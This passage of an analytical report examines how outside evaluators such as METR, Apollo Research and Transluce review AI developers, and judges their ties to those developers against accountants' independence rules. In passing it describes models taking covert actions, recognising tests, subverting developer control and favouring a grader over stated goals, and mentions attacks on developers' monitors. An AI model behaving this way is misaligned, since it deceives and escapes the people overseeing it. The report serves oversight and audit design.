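| Catastrophic risk from the July models was low | Risk, and whether Anthropic's conclusion about it was right | No |
| Those models had plausibly crossed the early-warning threshold | Capability, measured against a line in Anthropic's own framework | No, though it comes closest |
| "Roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two" | Anthropic's reasoning and how it reported its results | No |

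Crossing a capability threshold isn't a violation, so the threshold finding isn't a compliance finding, even though it compares Anthropic with its own framework. An auditor would ask whether Anthropic checked for the crossing when it was supposed to, who made the decision and on what evidence, and whether the company then did what its framework requires. If Larkfield had the same threshold, its auditor could answer most of those questions from dated records. She would have trouble judging whether Larkfield had reached a factor of two, since an interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes values below and above two. The words "expects" and "plausibly" in the definition would make that judgment harder.

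The finding about "roughly two" could also raise a legal question for an auditor. If Larkfield published "not yet by a factor of 2" in 2028 while describing a higher figure as plausible in its private report, the auditor would have to consider whether Larkfield had broken the Illinois ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk. METR didn't apply any such legal test to Anthropic.

An earlier METR review of Anthropic's reasoning was harsher. In May, METR (2026) examined the argument in Anthropic's February Risk Report that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected to the survey's sample size and wording, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a "no". It also objected that the argument overlooked how research could speed up substantially before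 AI fully automated it. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests of Claude Opus 4.6, and did not think Anthropic's report adequately supported the conclusion.

A capability test alone would not have exposed the miscounted answer. An attestation might not have either, unless the auditor's criteria covered how Anthropic prepared its risk reports. Reviews of reasoning are therefore useful in their own right, but they need reviewers who know the subject well enough to spot a bad argument for a correct conclusion.

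### How much the redactions cost the reader

In November, METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for those conclusions. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but some redactions were hard to describe clearly without revealing what Anthropic had removed.

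The loss is greater because much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to put it together. Cotra wants outsiders to be able to judge whether they would have read the evidence the same way METR did, but they can't. They would have lost little by taking METR's word for it if the evidence had all clearly supported one conclusion.

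Readers of an attestation don't see the evidence either, but the auditor measures the company against criteria they can read, follows a published standard on how much evidence she needs, and keeps a file that another auditor could inspect. For the redacted parts of the November reports, readers have to trust METR about as much as they would an auditor, without most of those protections.

Anthropic also had wider redaction rights in November than the October announcement suggests. It could redact any non-public information from the two reports, not just material in narrow categories. METR had started work two months before the announcement, which may explain the difference. Readers of the next METR report on Anthropic should check which redaction terms applied.

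A company's formal rights over a review don't reliably predict what it will cut. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes worked on *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) under older terms that let Anthropic veto the whole review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed no conclusions. However, the review was "relatively lightweight" and used only Anthropic's internal Risk Report, so Anthropic had less to protect than if the reviewers had seen more.

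### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised on 12 September that outside evaluators would get employee-like access to OpenAI as well. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four evaluators: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

Apollo has the broadest assignment. Six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months, as Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains. They will investigate whether models try to undermine their developers' control over them or over their successors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the four claims they will assess:

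- training did not encourage such subversion;
- strong tests do not bring it out;
- models have not attempted it during internal use;
- any reasoning behind it would be detectable.

As in a financial audit, the company makes claims first and an outsider then gathers evidence about them. But these four claims are about how models behave and whether anyone would notice, so Apollo could confirm them all even if OpenAI had broken its safety framework in other ways.

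METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, and will set its own priorities there. The two organisations also have a preliminary agreement for another assessment of OpenAI's monitoring. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training. It will publish some findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and nobody outside OpenAI should treat it as a check on the company.

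Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the narrowest access. Transluce staff get six weeks, starting in early December, to review how well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture deception and similar behaviour. They can use a handful of models, read raw chains of thought and examine selected tests and transcripts. OpenAI must approve each member of the team and decides whether to grant any further access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It writes that the arrangement is "not comparable" to employee-level access.

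Other researchers agree that the programme falls short of Altman's promise. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees. None can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance approaches Apollo's team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee who wants to report that a manager skipped a safety test would probably stay silent under that rule.

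OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and considers the assessors credible. He thinks OpenAI may well have met its commitments under the White House accord, but not Altman's stronger pledge. The published terms support the critics, since an ordinary employee wouldn't need permission to talk to a colleague.

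Apollo can't publish what employees tell it in these discussions unless it establishes the point independently or OpenAI provides a "formal attestation", which in this agreement means that OpenAI itself confirms the fact. In accounting terms, this is closer to a manager's written representation than to an auditor's opinion. If OpenAI declines to provide one, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the findings.

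| Review | What the company can do to the text | What the assessor can tell readers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| METR's October review of Anthropic's misalignment section | Veto it or redact any part | That Anthropic made no redactions |
| METR's two November reports on Anthropic | Redact any non-public information | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether findings depended on it |
| METR under the terms Anthropic announced in October | Redact within narrow categories, with no veto | Whether METR thinks the redactions are justified |
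| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Request redaction of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | How redactions affect the conclusions, and whether OpenAI refused to confirm something |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Request redaction of non-public information and bar results on internal-only models | Whether the restrictions affected the conclusions, and which requests for access OpenAI refused |

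Apollo argues for working inside companies partly because of what happens before release, so the ban on publishing results about internal-only models removes much of the public benefit of embedding. Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That committee could act on them, but the public would have to trust it to do so.

### Where these reviews fall on a scale of assurance

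In January 2026, Brundage and many co-authors, including staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, proposed four AI Assurance Levels to show readers how much confidence an audit supports. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly draw conclusions about a particular system. At the higher levels, they rely less on the company's statements and examine more of the company.

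AAL-1 was the best existing practice at the time, and Brundage recommends it as a baseline for all frontier AI. AAL-2, the near-term goal for the leading developers, requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader view of risks across the company. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at AAL-3 or AAL-4. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out materially significant deception by the company, which accountants don't promise even when they give reasonable assurance.

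The scale predates the embedded reviews, so their placements here are judgements, not official ratings. METR's ten-day evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1 fits AAL-1 because it covered one model and relied mainly on Anthropic's benchmark scores and answers. The October review of Anthropic's misalignment section probably belongs no higher, because the reviewers read a single internal document.

METR's November work falls between AAL-1 and AAL-2. METR asked a question about the whole company, interviewed staff and compared Anthropic's private figures with its public statements, but the work covered only one kind of risk and depended on Anthropic's data. Apollo's pilot could reach a similar level if OpenAI provides the access it has described, while Transluce's looks closer to AAL-1. These two placements are provisional because neither organisation has published its findings.

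An attestation of Larkfield's compliance is harder to place on Brundage's levels. The auditor might inspect original logs and take very little on trust, as at a high level, yet examine only two promises, as at a low one. Brundage's levels combine the strength of the evidence with the breadth of the audit, whereas reasonable and limited assurance describe only how confident the auditor is about the criteria she was given. A developer that wants both a Brundage level and reasonable or limited assurance should specify them separately in the contract.

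## What independence requires of an auditor, and the evidence that it matters

Outsiders can rely on an auditor's signature only if they believe the auditor would have reported bad news as readily as good. Accountants have turned this idea into detailed rules. A randomised experiment on pollution auditors in India shows how badly audits can go when the audited company chooses and pays the auditor, but it didn't test what happens when the auditor and the company do research together.

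### Being impartial and looking impartial

The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA) writes a code of ethics that accounting bodies in many countries use. The code divides independence into two parts (IESBA, 2025). Independence of mind means that nothing compromises the auditor's professional judgement when she reaches her conclusion. Independence in appearance means that she avoids any situation in which "a reasonable and informed third party" would probably conclude that she had lost her integrity, objectivity or scepticism.

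An auditor who owned Larkfield shares might judge the company honestly, but her readers couldn't know that. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) quotes a 1984 Supreme Court opinion on this point, which says that it isn't enough for a company's financial statements to be accurate, because "the public must also perceive them as being accurate". An assessor who defends a tie to a developer by pointing out that nobody has ever found bias in its reports has therefore addressed their accuracy, but not whether the public perceives them as accurate.

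The informed outsider in IESBA's test is an imaginary person who knows enough to judge the matter impartially and weighs all the relevant facts that the auditor knew or should have known. This person doesn't have to be an accountant, but for an AI audit would presumably need to understand how evaluators work with developers, including why evaluators need access to unreleased models.

### The five threats

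Fernhill is a fictional evaluation organisation. In 2027 it helped Larkfield design its hacking test. It also publishes research with Larkfield's safety team and uses the company's models free of charge. Larkfield now wants Fernhill to audit the company's compliance with its own safety framework during 2028.

IESBA sorts threats to independence into five categories, and Fernhill could face all of them:

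- **Self-interest:** a financial or other interest influences the auditor's judgement. Fernhill's next study may depend on Larkfield's models.
- **Self-review:** the auditor relies on earlier work by herself or a colleague without judging it properly. If the criteria require an adequate hacking test, Fernhill would be marking its own test.
- **Advocacy:** she promotes the client's position so far that she is no longer objective. Fernhill might have told legislators that Larkfield's framework was the best in the industry.
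- **Familiarity:** a long or close relationship makes her too sympathetic to the client or too ready to accept its work. Fernhill's researchers may find it hard to believe that their co-authors backdated a log.
- **Intimidation:** real or perceived pressure deters her from acting objectively. Larkfield wouldn't have to threaten to withdraw its models if Fernhill already feared that it would.

These categories overlap. Free access, for example, could create both a self-interest threat and an intimidation threat. The AICPA's code takes a similar approach but lists seven threats, partly because it treats taking part in management as a separate threat.

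### What an auditor has to do about a threat

An auditor who finds a threat to her independence must decide whether it is acceptable, meaning that an informed outsider would probably still consider her independent. She has to consider the combined effect of several threats, so Fernhill couldn't excuse its ties one at a time. If the threat is too serious, she must end the interest or relationship that causes it, apply a safeguard that reduces it enough, or decline the job.

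IESBA's examples of safeguards include using different people for advice and for assurance, and having the assurance work reviewed by someone who took no part in the advice. A large accounting firm can do both fairly easily. These safeguards would be less convincing at an organisation with 30 staff who know each other well and all depend on the same company for their research.

The size of the self-review threat also depends on the criteria. Suppose Larkfield had promised only to run the hacking test before each release. Fernhill could check the dates without judging whether its test was any good, so the threat would be fairly small. If Larkfield had promised to use an adequate test, Fernhill would have to decide whether its own work was adequate. Assigning a different employee would help only if an informed outsider believed that this employee could fail a colleague's work.

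The auditor must also be independent throughout the period her report covers and while she does the work, so ending Fernhill's ties on the day it signs the audit contract doesn't solve everything. For a report on 2028 that she signs in April 2029, she must be independent from 1 January 2028 until April 2029. Fernhill designed the test before this period, but IESBA also requires an auditor to consider whether previous services to the client create a threat to independence. A developer should therefore choose its auditor before the year begins.

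### The rules that a research tie could touch

The IESBA code has a part for assurance other than audits and reviews of financial statements. It expressly covers assurance on compliance with laws or regulations, so it fits an Illinois audit better than rules for financial auditors do. The best-known American rule is Rule 2-01, in the SEC's *Qualifications and Reports of Accountants*. Under its general test, an auditor isn't independent if a reasonable investor who knew all the relevant facts would conclude that she couldn't be impartial. The SEC first asks whether a relationship or service:

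- gives the auditor and client a mutual or conflicting interest;
- puts the auditor in the position of auditing her own work;
- has her acting as the client's management or employee;
- makes her an advocate for the client.

Neither body has a rule about joint research as such. A research tie can still break a rule because of what comes with it.

**Money and gifts.** The SEC and IESBA both prohibit an auditor from owning shares in the client or charging a fee that depends on the result. The SEC also prohibits the client from investing in the audit firm. Both allow an ordinary fee from the client, although IESBA considers it a self-interest threat that the auditor has to evaluate. The IESBA code allows gifts only if their value is "trivial and inconsequential", and free use of Larkfield's models for Fernhill's own studies could easily be worth more than that. Access needed for the audit itself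 is harder to call a gift, since the auditor gets only evidence from it. An auditor can usually buy access for her own purposes at the normal price, because both bodies allow ordinary purchases.

**Joint work.** Rule 2-01 bars "any direct or material indirect business relationship" with an audit client, apart from professional services to the client and ordinary purchases from it. The rule doesn't settle whether an unpaid study counts as business. SEC staff answer questions about business relationships in *Application of the Commission's Rules on Auditor Independence*, but their answers are not rules. IESBA's examples of close business relationships include developing products together that either party sells or licenses to others. If Fernhill and Larkfield built a monitoring tool that Larkfield licensed to its customers, Fernhill could audit Larkfield only if the relationship was insignificant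 to both and any financial interest was immaterial. A jointly written paper that nobody sells doesn't fit this example. But IESBA warns accountants not to assume that whatever the code doesn't prohibit is allowed, and a long series of joint papers could still create a familiarity threat.

**Jobs.** Under Rule 2-01, nobody on an audit firm's professional staff may also work for the client. A former Larkfield employee could join the firm, but could not take part in or influence any audit covering her time at Larkfield. IESBA's narrower ban for compliance work keeps someone off the team if, during the period under audit, she was a director or officer of the client or an employee with significant influence over what the team is examining.

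These rules matter for embedded assessments too. An outsider can read Larkfield's internal messages and question its staff without becoming an employee, but if she also runs the company's system for monitoring its AI agents, she comes much closer to doing management's job. Rule 2-01 lists an "ongoing monitoring function" among the services an auditor may not provide, and IESBA treats responsibility for monitoring internal controls as a management responsibility.

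**Advice and design.** The SEC's list of prohibited services focuses on financial statements and includes bookkeeping, valuations and the design of financial information systems. A hacking test isn't on the list, so it would have to be judged under the SEC's general test. IESBA gives an example closer to Fernhill's case, in which a firm designs IT controls and then gives assurance on a report about them. Advice is still possible if Larkfield's managers make the decisions and take responsibility for them, but the auditor has to consider how much her later conclusion would depend on that advice.

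**Length of service.** The lead partner on the audit of an American listed company must generally step down after five consecutive years and stay off that audit for another five. IESBA sets no fixed limit for other assurance work. If the firm decides that only rotation will remove the threat to independence, it has to choose a long enough break to do so.

### Laboratories, inspectors and certifiers

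Outside accountancy, the main impartiality rules come from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). They set different requirements for testing a product and for certifying it.

ISO/IEC 17025, which covers testing laboratories, requires a laboratory to keep looking for risks to its impartiality and to eliminate or minimise those it finds. It doesn't require the laboratory to be separate from the company whose products it tests, so a manufacturer's in-house laboratory can be accredited. The 2012 edition of ISO/IEC 17020 divides inspection bodies into three types. Type A bodies must be independent of the parties involved, type B bodies inspect only for the organisation they belong to, and type C bodies may also design or make the kind of thing they inspect if they keep those responsibilities separate from inspection.

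Certifiers face stricter limits. Under ISO/IEC 17065, an organisation that certifies a product may not design it, make it or give its client consultancy on it. ISO/IEC 17021-1 similarly prohibits organisations that certify management systems from offering consultancy on such systems. A management system is a company's policies and procedures for running some part of its business.

Fernhill might therefore be acceptable as a testing laboratory for Heron and unacceptable as a certifier of Larkfield's safety procedures. It makes sense to be more lenient with a laboratory because it reports what happened under a described method, which another laboratory can often repeat, while a certifier decides whether the client passes. But this argument is weaker for an AI evaluator if nobody else can access the model to repeat the test.

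### Whom the rules bind

| Rules | Whom they bind | Do they bind an AI evaluator that isn't an accounting firm? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SEC Rule 2-01 | By law, accountants who audit companies that file accounts with the SEC | No |
| IESBA code | Accountants whose professional body or regulator has adopted it | No |
| AICPA code | AICPA members, and other accountants in states whose licensing boards apply it | No |
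| ISO/IEC standards | Organisations that seek accreditation, or that a law or contract requires to comply | Only if it seeks accreditation or has to comply for one of those reasons |

Rule 2-01 is the only one of these that is itself a law. In it, the SEC defines "accountant" as a registered accounting firm, a certified public accountant or a public accountant. Even if Larkfield's shares traded in New York, the rule would bind the firm that audits its accounts, but probably not a different firm that attests only to its safety framework. The AICPA's rules extend into accountants' private lives. Its *Plain English Guide to Independence* (2008) has chapters on their relatives and investments, and covers what happens when an accountant is considering a job with a client.

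No evaluator has to follow any of these rules just because it tests AI models. A developer could still require them in a contract, and IESBA could write rules for AI assurance. IFAC's *Proportionality of the IESBA Code* (2026) shows that the code now covers sustainability assurance practitioners as well as accountants, so IESBA has already extended it to a new subject once.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

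Good evidence on whether independence changes what auditors report is hard to get, because researchers rarely know what an auditor should have reported. In *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues solved this problem by sending other people to remeasure the same pollution.

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat had required industrial plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year and measure pollutants in its water and smoke. Under the rules, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose the right to practise. Yet before the study began, the regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the audits were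 unreliable.

The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* reports that the regulator approved the changes and was part of the study team. The researchers randomly assigned about half of the plants to a reformed system and left the others under the existing one.

| | Existing system | Reformed system |
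| --- | --- | --- |
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant | A central pool of money |
| Fee per audit | About 24,000 rupees on average | 45,000 rupees in the first year; 35,000 to 52,500 in the second, depending on accuracy |
| Rechecks | Late in the second year, without warning, for research only | A random 20 percent of readings, throughout |

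Staff from engineering colleges did the rechecks, measuring the same pollutants at the same places. In the reformed system, they usually came within a couple of weeks of the auditor's visit. Auditors in that system knew they might be rechecked, but not when.

Under the existing system, the audits were very inaccurate. For particles in smoke, auditors put 7 percent of readings above the legal limit, while the rechecks put 59 percent above it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, between 75 and 100 percent of it. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as within the limit. Many auditors probably took no proper measurements, since a full audit of a typical plant would have cost around 40,000 rupees, far more than plants were paying.

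The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent, but auditors still reported suspiciously many readings just below the limit. Some firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a plant in the reformed system, where its incentives were different. The improvement therefore can't be explained by more honest firms joining the reform.

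The reform also reduced average pollution, which was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group about six months after the last audits (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary). Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Duflo and colleagues' explanation is that honest audits made plants cleaner mainly where the regulator was likely to punish violations. The regulator threatened to close a plant or cut off its power in fewer than 10 percent of cases just above the limit, but in more than 70 percent of cases at over ten times the limit.

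The experiment can't show which part of the reform mattered most, because every plant in the reformed group got all of its parts, but two findings offer clues. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when auditors' pay began to depend on accuracy. At plants under the existing system, auditors also reported more accurately after someone had recently rechecked one of their other audits. Duflo and colleagues doubt that higher pay alone would have changed much, since an auditor whom nobody checks could take the extra money without reporting more accurately.

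### Credit ratings, drug trials and consulting

The Gujarat evidence comes from one industry in one state, and the auditors there were doing something close to fraud. Studies in other fields suggest that conflicts of interest can also affect more sophisticated work, though these studies were not experiments.

Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two credit-rating agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by those companies and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

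*Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) combined studies of published research on drugs and medical devices. Industry-sponsored research was about 27 percent more likely than other research to report that a product worked, and about 34 percent more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. The sponsored research generally scored no worse on standard measures of method, so the bias may come from choices that those measures miss, such as testing a new drug against a weak alternative or leaving disappointing results unpublished. The equivalent danger in an AI audit would be an auditor carefully checking criteria that the developer knew it could meet.

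The evidence on audit firms that sell other services is much more mixed. The SEC's *Revision of the Commission's Auditor Independence Requirements* addressed these services in 2000, and researchers soon had data to test whether the concern about independence was justified. Frankel, Johnson and Nelson (2002) found that companies that bought relatively more of these services from their auditors showed more signs of manipulated earnings. Ashbaugh, LaFond and Mayhew (2003) questioned that result using different measures. DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) found no sign that fees for other services made auditors less willing to warn that a client might fail.

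Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz (2004) found that companies that bought tax services from their auditors had to correct their published accounts less often. This may be because auditors who do a client's taxes learn things that help them audit it. But better-run companies may be more likely to buy tax advice from their auditors, so the study doesn't prove that the services helped.

### How far this evidence applies to research ties

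The strongest evidence concerns who chooses and pays the auditor, and it applies fairly directly to AI companies. A developer under the Illinois Act chooses and pays its own auditor, as the plants in Gujarat did. Gujarat had a rotation limit and penalties for false reports, but false reporting was still widespread while hardly anyone checked the auditors' work. Audits of AI companies are harder to recheck, though. An engineering college can measure the same chimney ten days later, but someone rechecking Larkfield's audit would need its confidential logs.

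None of these studies measured joint research between an assessor and the company it assesses, and none concerned AI. Applying them to research ties assumes that access to models and data influences an evaluator much as a fee would. This is plausible for an organisation whose work would stop without that access, but less so for one that works with many developers and can also test public models, because no single company could harm it as much by withdrawing access.

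Familiarity is a different problem, because co-authors can come to trust each other even when neither needs anything from the other. Duflo and colleagues cite psychological work by Bazerman and his co-authors, who argue that auditors can't remain impartial when they are deeply involved in their clients' interests. Such involvement is closer to a research tie than anything in the pollution experiment. Auditors in Gujarat spent about a day at each plant three times a year, so the experiment provides little evidence about people who work together for months.

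The mixed results on audit firms' other services suggest that research ties may also have a benefit. An evaluator that has studied Larkfield's monitoring system may know which logs to ask for and which explanations to doubt, while one new to the system could miss a serious violation. Researchers could test this directly by giving evaluators with and without research ties the same records, including some planted violations, and comparing what each group found and reported. The results could show whether close collaborators find more problems and whether they are as willing as other evaluators to report them in writing.

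## Testing evaluators' ties to developers against the auditors' rules

Testing AI models does not by itself make METR, Apollo Research or Transluce subject to accountants' independence rules. But a developer that needs an Illinois auditor in 2028 may well ask one of them, so it matters whether that evaluator could sign a compliance opinion on a company it already works with. Under the accountants' rules, some ties bar an organisation from an audit, while others are allowed with a safeguard. If no specific rule covers a tie, the auditor must consider what an informed outsider would conclude about its independence.

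Under METR's conflict-of-interest policy, which Bak-Coleman quotes, staff write down the full details of any conflict and ask whether "a reasonable person not affiliated with METR" who read them would trust the assessment materially less. This is close to the auditors' test of appearance, but METR promises to mitigate conflicts where possible and disclose the rest, whereas an auditor who can't reduce a serious threat has to decline the job. METR could therefore handle a tie as its policy requires and still be unable to act as an auditor.

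A tie is not in itself evidence that an evaluator softened a finding, and the auditors' rules don't require such evidence.

### Helping to write a safety framework

An auditor measures a company against its safety framework, so an evaluator that helped write the framework may be judging its own work. METR contributed to the earliest frameworks. It says that it prototyped the approach of scaling safeguards to measured capabilities, and that many developers have since adopted policies based on it. Anthropic published the first such policy on 19 September 2023 and thanked METR, then called ARC Evals, for its expertise, particularly in testing whether models can act autonomously. A week later, METR described the basic components of these policies and explained why it found them promising.

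METR therefore came up with the general idea and advised on one company's version of it. It did not write Anthropic's commitments, which Anthropic has since revised several times.

As with Fernhill's hacking test, the self-review threat would be small if METR only had to check dates. It would be larger if Anthropic's framework promised "adequate" tests of autonomy, because METR's advice may have shaped what Anthropic took "adequate" to mean.

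The advocacy threat in IESBA's code is about promoting a client's position. METR's public support for these policies seems to fall outside it, because METR was promoting a kind of policy that any developer could adopt.

METR could probably address the independence problem raised by its 2023 advice to Anthropic with a safeguard, such as keeping the people who gave the advice off the audit. Anthropic's managers made the decisions, and the advice is years older than any period an Illinois audit would cover. Drafting a developer's framework or controls shortly before auditing them would be much harder to excuse, and should rule an organisation out as the auditor.

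### Studying a developer's safety training together

Apollo Research has worked with OpenAI on several studies, which Apollo describes as stress-testing OpenAI's training against scheming and investigating how models' awareness of tests and oversight affects their behaviour. In the stress-testing study, published in September 2025, the researchers looked for covert actions, such as a model deliberately hiding something relevant from its user. After OpenAI trained its o3 model not to take such actions, their rate fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent on tasks unlike those in the training. The researchers warned that part of the drop might have come from the model recognising that it was being tested.

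Publishing this together creates a familiarity threat. It also gives Apollo a reputation to protect. Having helped report a thirtyfold improvement, Apollo might be slow to conclude that the training doesn't work. No specific rule bars joint publication, and for one paper, it might be enough to use auditors who didn't co-write it. That would be harder if a small organisation had published a long series of such papers.

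Helping to build the training would be more serious. Apollo describes its role as testing OpenAI's interventions, which is closer to auditing than to design. But testers' findings often shape the next version of what they test. If OpenAI changed its training on Apollo's advice and then used that training on a model Apollo had to judge, Apollo would be reviewing something it had helped to make.

The current pilot comes close to this situation. The claims Apollo is assessing inside OpenAI include that training did not encourage models to subvert human control and that strong tests don't bring such behaviour out. Apollo has already studied both subjects with OpenAI, which is a good reason to choose it as an evaluator, because few other organisations would know where to look. But the same history could disqualify Apollo from signing an opinion that the training was adequate. It would matter much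 less for an opinion on whether OpenAI ran a promised test by a promised date.

Apollo's main answer to doubts about the pilot is "meta-transparency", its term for OpenAI's agreement to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. This helps readers judge the report, but it doesn't remove a self-review threat. A better argument in Apollo's favour is that its joint work with OpenAI has produced findings that must have been unwelcome to the company. In one study, as reinforcement learning went on, models increasingly put the grader's preferences ahead of those stated by OpenAI's leadership. This shows that joint research can produce bad news for a developer, at least when the news is about a general problem and not about whether the company broke a promise.

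Apollo also offers a monitoring product called Watcher. If a developer used Watcher as a safety control, Apollo couldn't credibly audit whether that control worked, even if the two had never written a paper together.

### Sharing test methods

In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, Barnes wrote that METR aims to build evaluation protocols that governments, developers' own teams and other organisations can use. If it succeeds, METR will have a self-review problem with every developer that uses its protocols to meet a safety framework. METR could still check that a developer ran the protocol on the right version of a model, but someone else would have to decide whether the protocol was good enough.

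METR has also advised OpenAI on its methods. In October 2025, METR published a summary of its recommendations for OpenAI's risk experiments on gpt-oss, a pair of models with downloadable weights, and of OpenAI's response. Under IESBA's limits on advice, this work needn't bar METR from auditing OpenAI later if OpenAI's managers made the decisions themselves. Publishing the recommendations makes that easier to check, because outsiders can compare what METR proposed with what OpenAI did.

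METR's attacks on developers' monitoring systems are less of a problem. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitors and found several new vulnerabilities, and a later exercise at OpenAI also found new ones. An auditor does much the same thing when she tests a control, and she can recommend improvements too. She would break the rules if she designed the repair or ran the monitor, because she would be doing management's work.

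### Depending on a developer for other research

A developer has to give an evaluator some access for an evaluation, just as a company has to show an auditor its records. Access for the evaluator's other studies is different because it benefits the evaluator. In an undated fundraising post for METR, elizabethbarnes wrote that several labs give it "ongoing free access for research" even when it isn't conducting a specific evaluation. She gave this as an example of why METR is "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives".

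METR could thus lose both its next evaluation and access it needs for unrelated research if it writes a harsh report. This risk creates both a self-interest threat and an intimidation threat. METR has some protection because it gets access from several companies and can test public models without anyone's permission. But an ordinary customer account wouldn't give it access to an unreleased model or a raw chain of thought.

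No rule covers research access, so the general test applies to this tie. A contract could guarantee the access for a fixed period, regardless of what METR reports. Without such a guarantee, an evaluator whose main research depends on one developer's unreleased models shouldn't sign a compliance opinion on that developer.

### Payment and free computing credits

METR doesn't accept funding from AI companies but uses "significant free tokens" for evaluations, research and engineering. Gyges objects that tokens are the main product these companies sell. He is sure METR would never resell them, but thinks they would fetch many millions of dollars if it did.

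METR's policy is nearly the reverse of the auditors' rules. Auditors may take an ordinary fee from the client, but IESBA lets them accept gifts only of trivial value. METR refuses such fees but accepts free tokens that may be worth a lot. Refusing cash removes a conflict of interest, but free tokens for METR's own research would probably still bar it from auditing the company that provided them.

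For research that needs only public models, METR could solve the problem by buying tokens at the normal price. It raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, according to its list of updates, so it could presumably pay for much of its own use.

Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy*, by contrast, allows it to sell evaluations to developers if it discloses the payment and requires the developer to do the same. Transluce had done no paid evaluations when it last updated the policy in November 2026. It takes no fee for its pilot at OpenAI, but OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and a temporary workspace. Auditors also work in clients' offices, so support limited to the assessment shouldn't bar an evaluator from auditing.

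### The dispute over FrontierMath

A dispute over a mathematics benchmark shows that keeping a payment secret can do more damage than the payment itself. In November 2024, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, released FrontierMath, a set of hundreds of original problems, many of them very hard even for professional mathematicians. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25 percent, compared with less than 2 percent for earlier models. Epoch then disclosed that OpenAI had funded the benchmark.

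Critics objected in January 2025 that some mathematicians who wrote problems hadn't known about the funding. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch replied that its contract had prevented it from disclosing the arrangement until around the o3 announcement, and admitted that it should have pushed harder for transparency. It said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and that a separate set, which OpenAI couldn't see, would allow an independent check.

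The dispute didn't establish that OpenAI had trained on the benchmark. In April 2025, Epoch tested the public release of OpenAI's o3 model, which scored about 10 percent. That score doesn't show cheating either, because OpenAI had tested a different version with more computing power, and the set of problems had changed.

The fee alone wouldn't have disqualified an auditor, but the secrecy probably would have, because readers couldn't take into account a relationship they didn't know about. A verbal promise is also a weak safeguard when the company has the answers. The problems were still useful for testing models, including those from OpenAI's rivals.

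### Access that the developer can withdraw

Gyges points out that METR's staff know Anthropic can remove them if they don't "play nice". Transluce is in a similar position at OpenAI, which decides whether to grant requests for further access during the six-week pilot. Transluce and OpenAI also intend to carry out a more complete assessment in early 2027 but haven't settled the details, so Transluce will be writing its first report while hoping for better terms for the second.

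Ordinary auditors face this threat too, since a company that dislikes its auditor can usually choose another. The rules require the auditor to manage the self-interest and intimidation this can create, but they don't automatically bar the audit. Transluce has two useful safeguards. It will publish which requests OpenAI refused, and it can take a dispute directly to the OpenAI Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee. An auditor would also want the developer to disclose any early dismissal and the disagreement behind it, as American listed companies must when they replace their financial auditor.

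The company's power to approve the report is a bigger obstacle. METR's (2026) evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol opens with a "note on independence" disclosing that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the post. METR was right to disclose this, but no auditor could sign a compliance opinion that the client could block. The terms Anthropic announced in October give the company no such veto.

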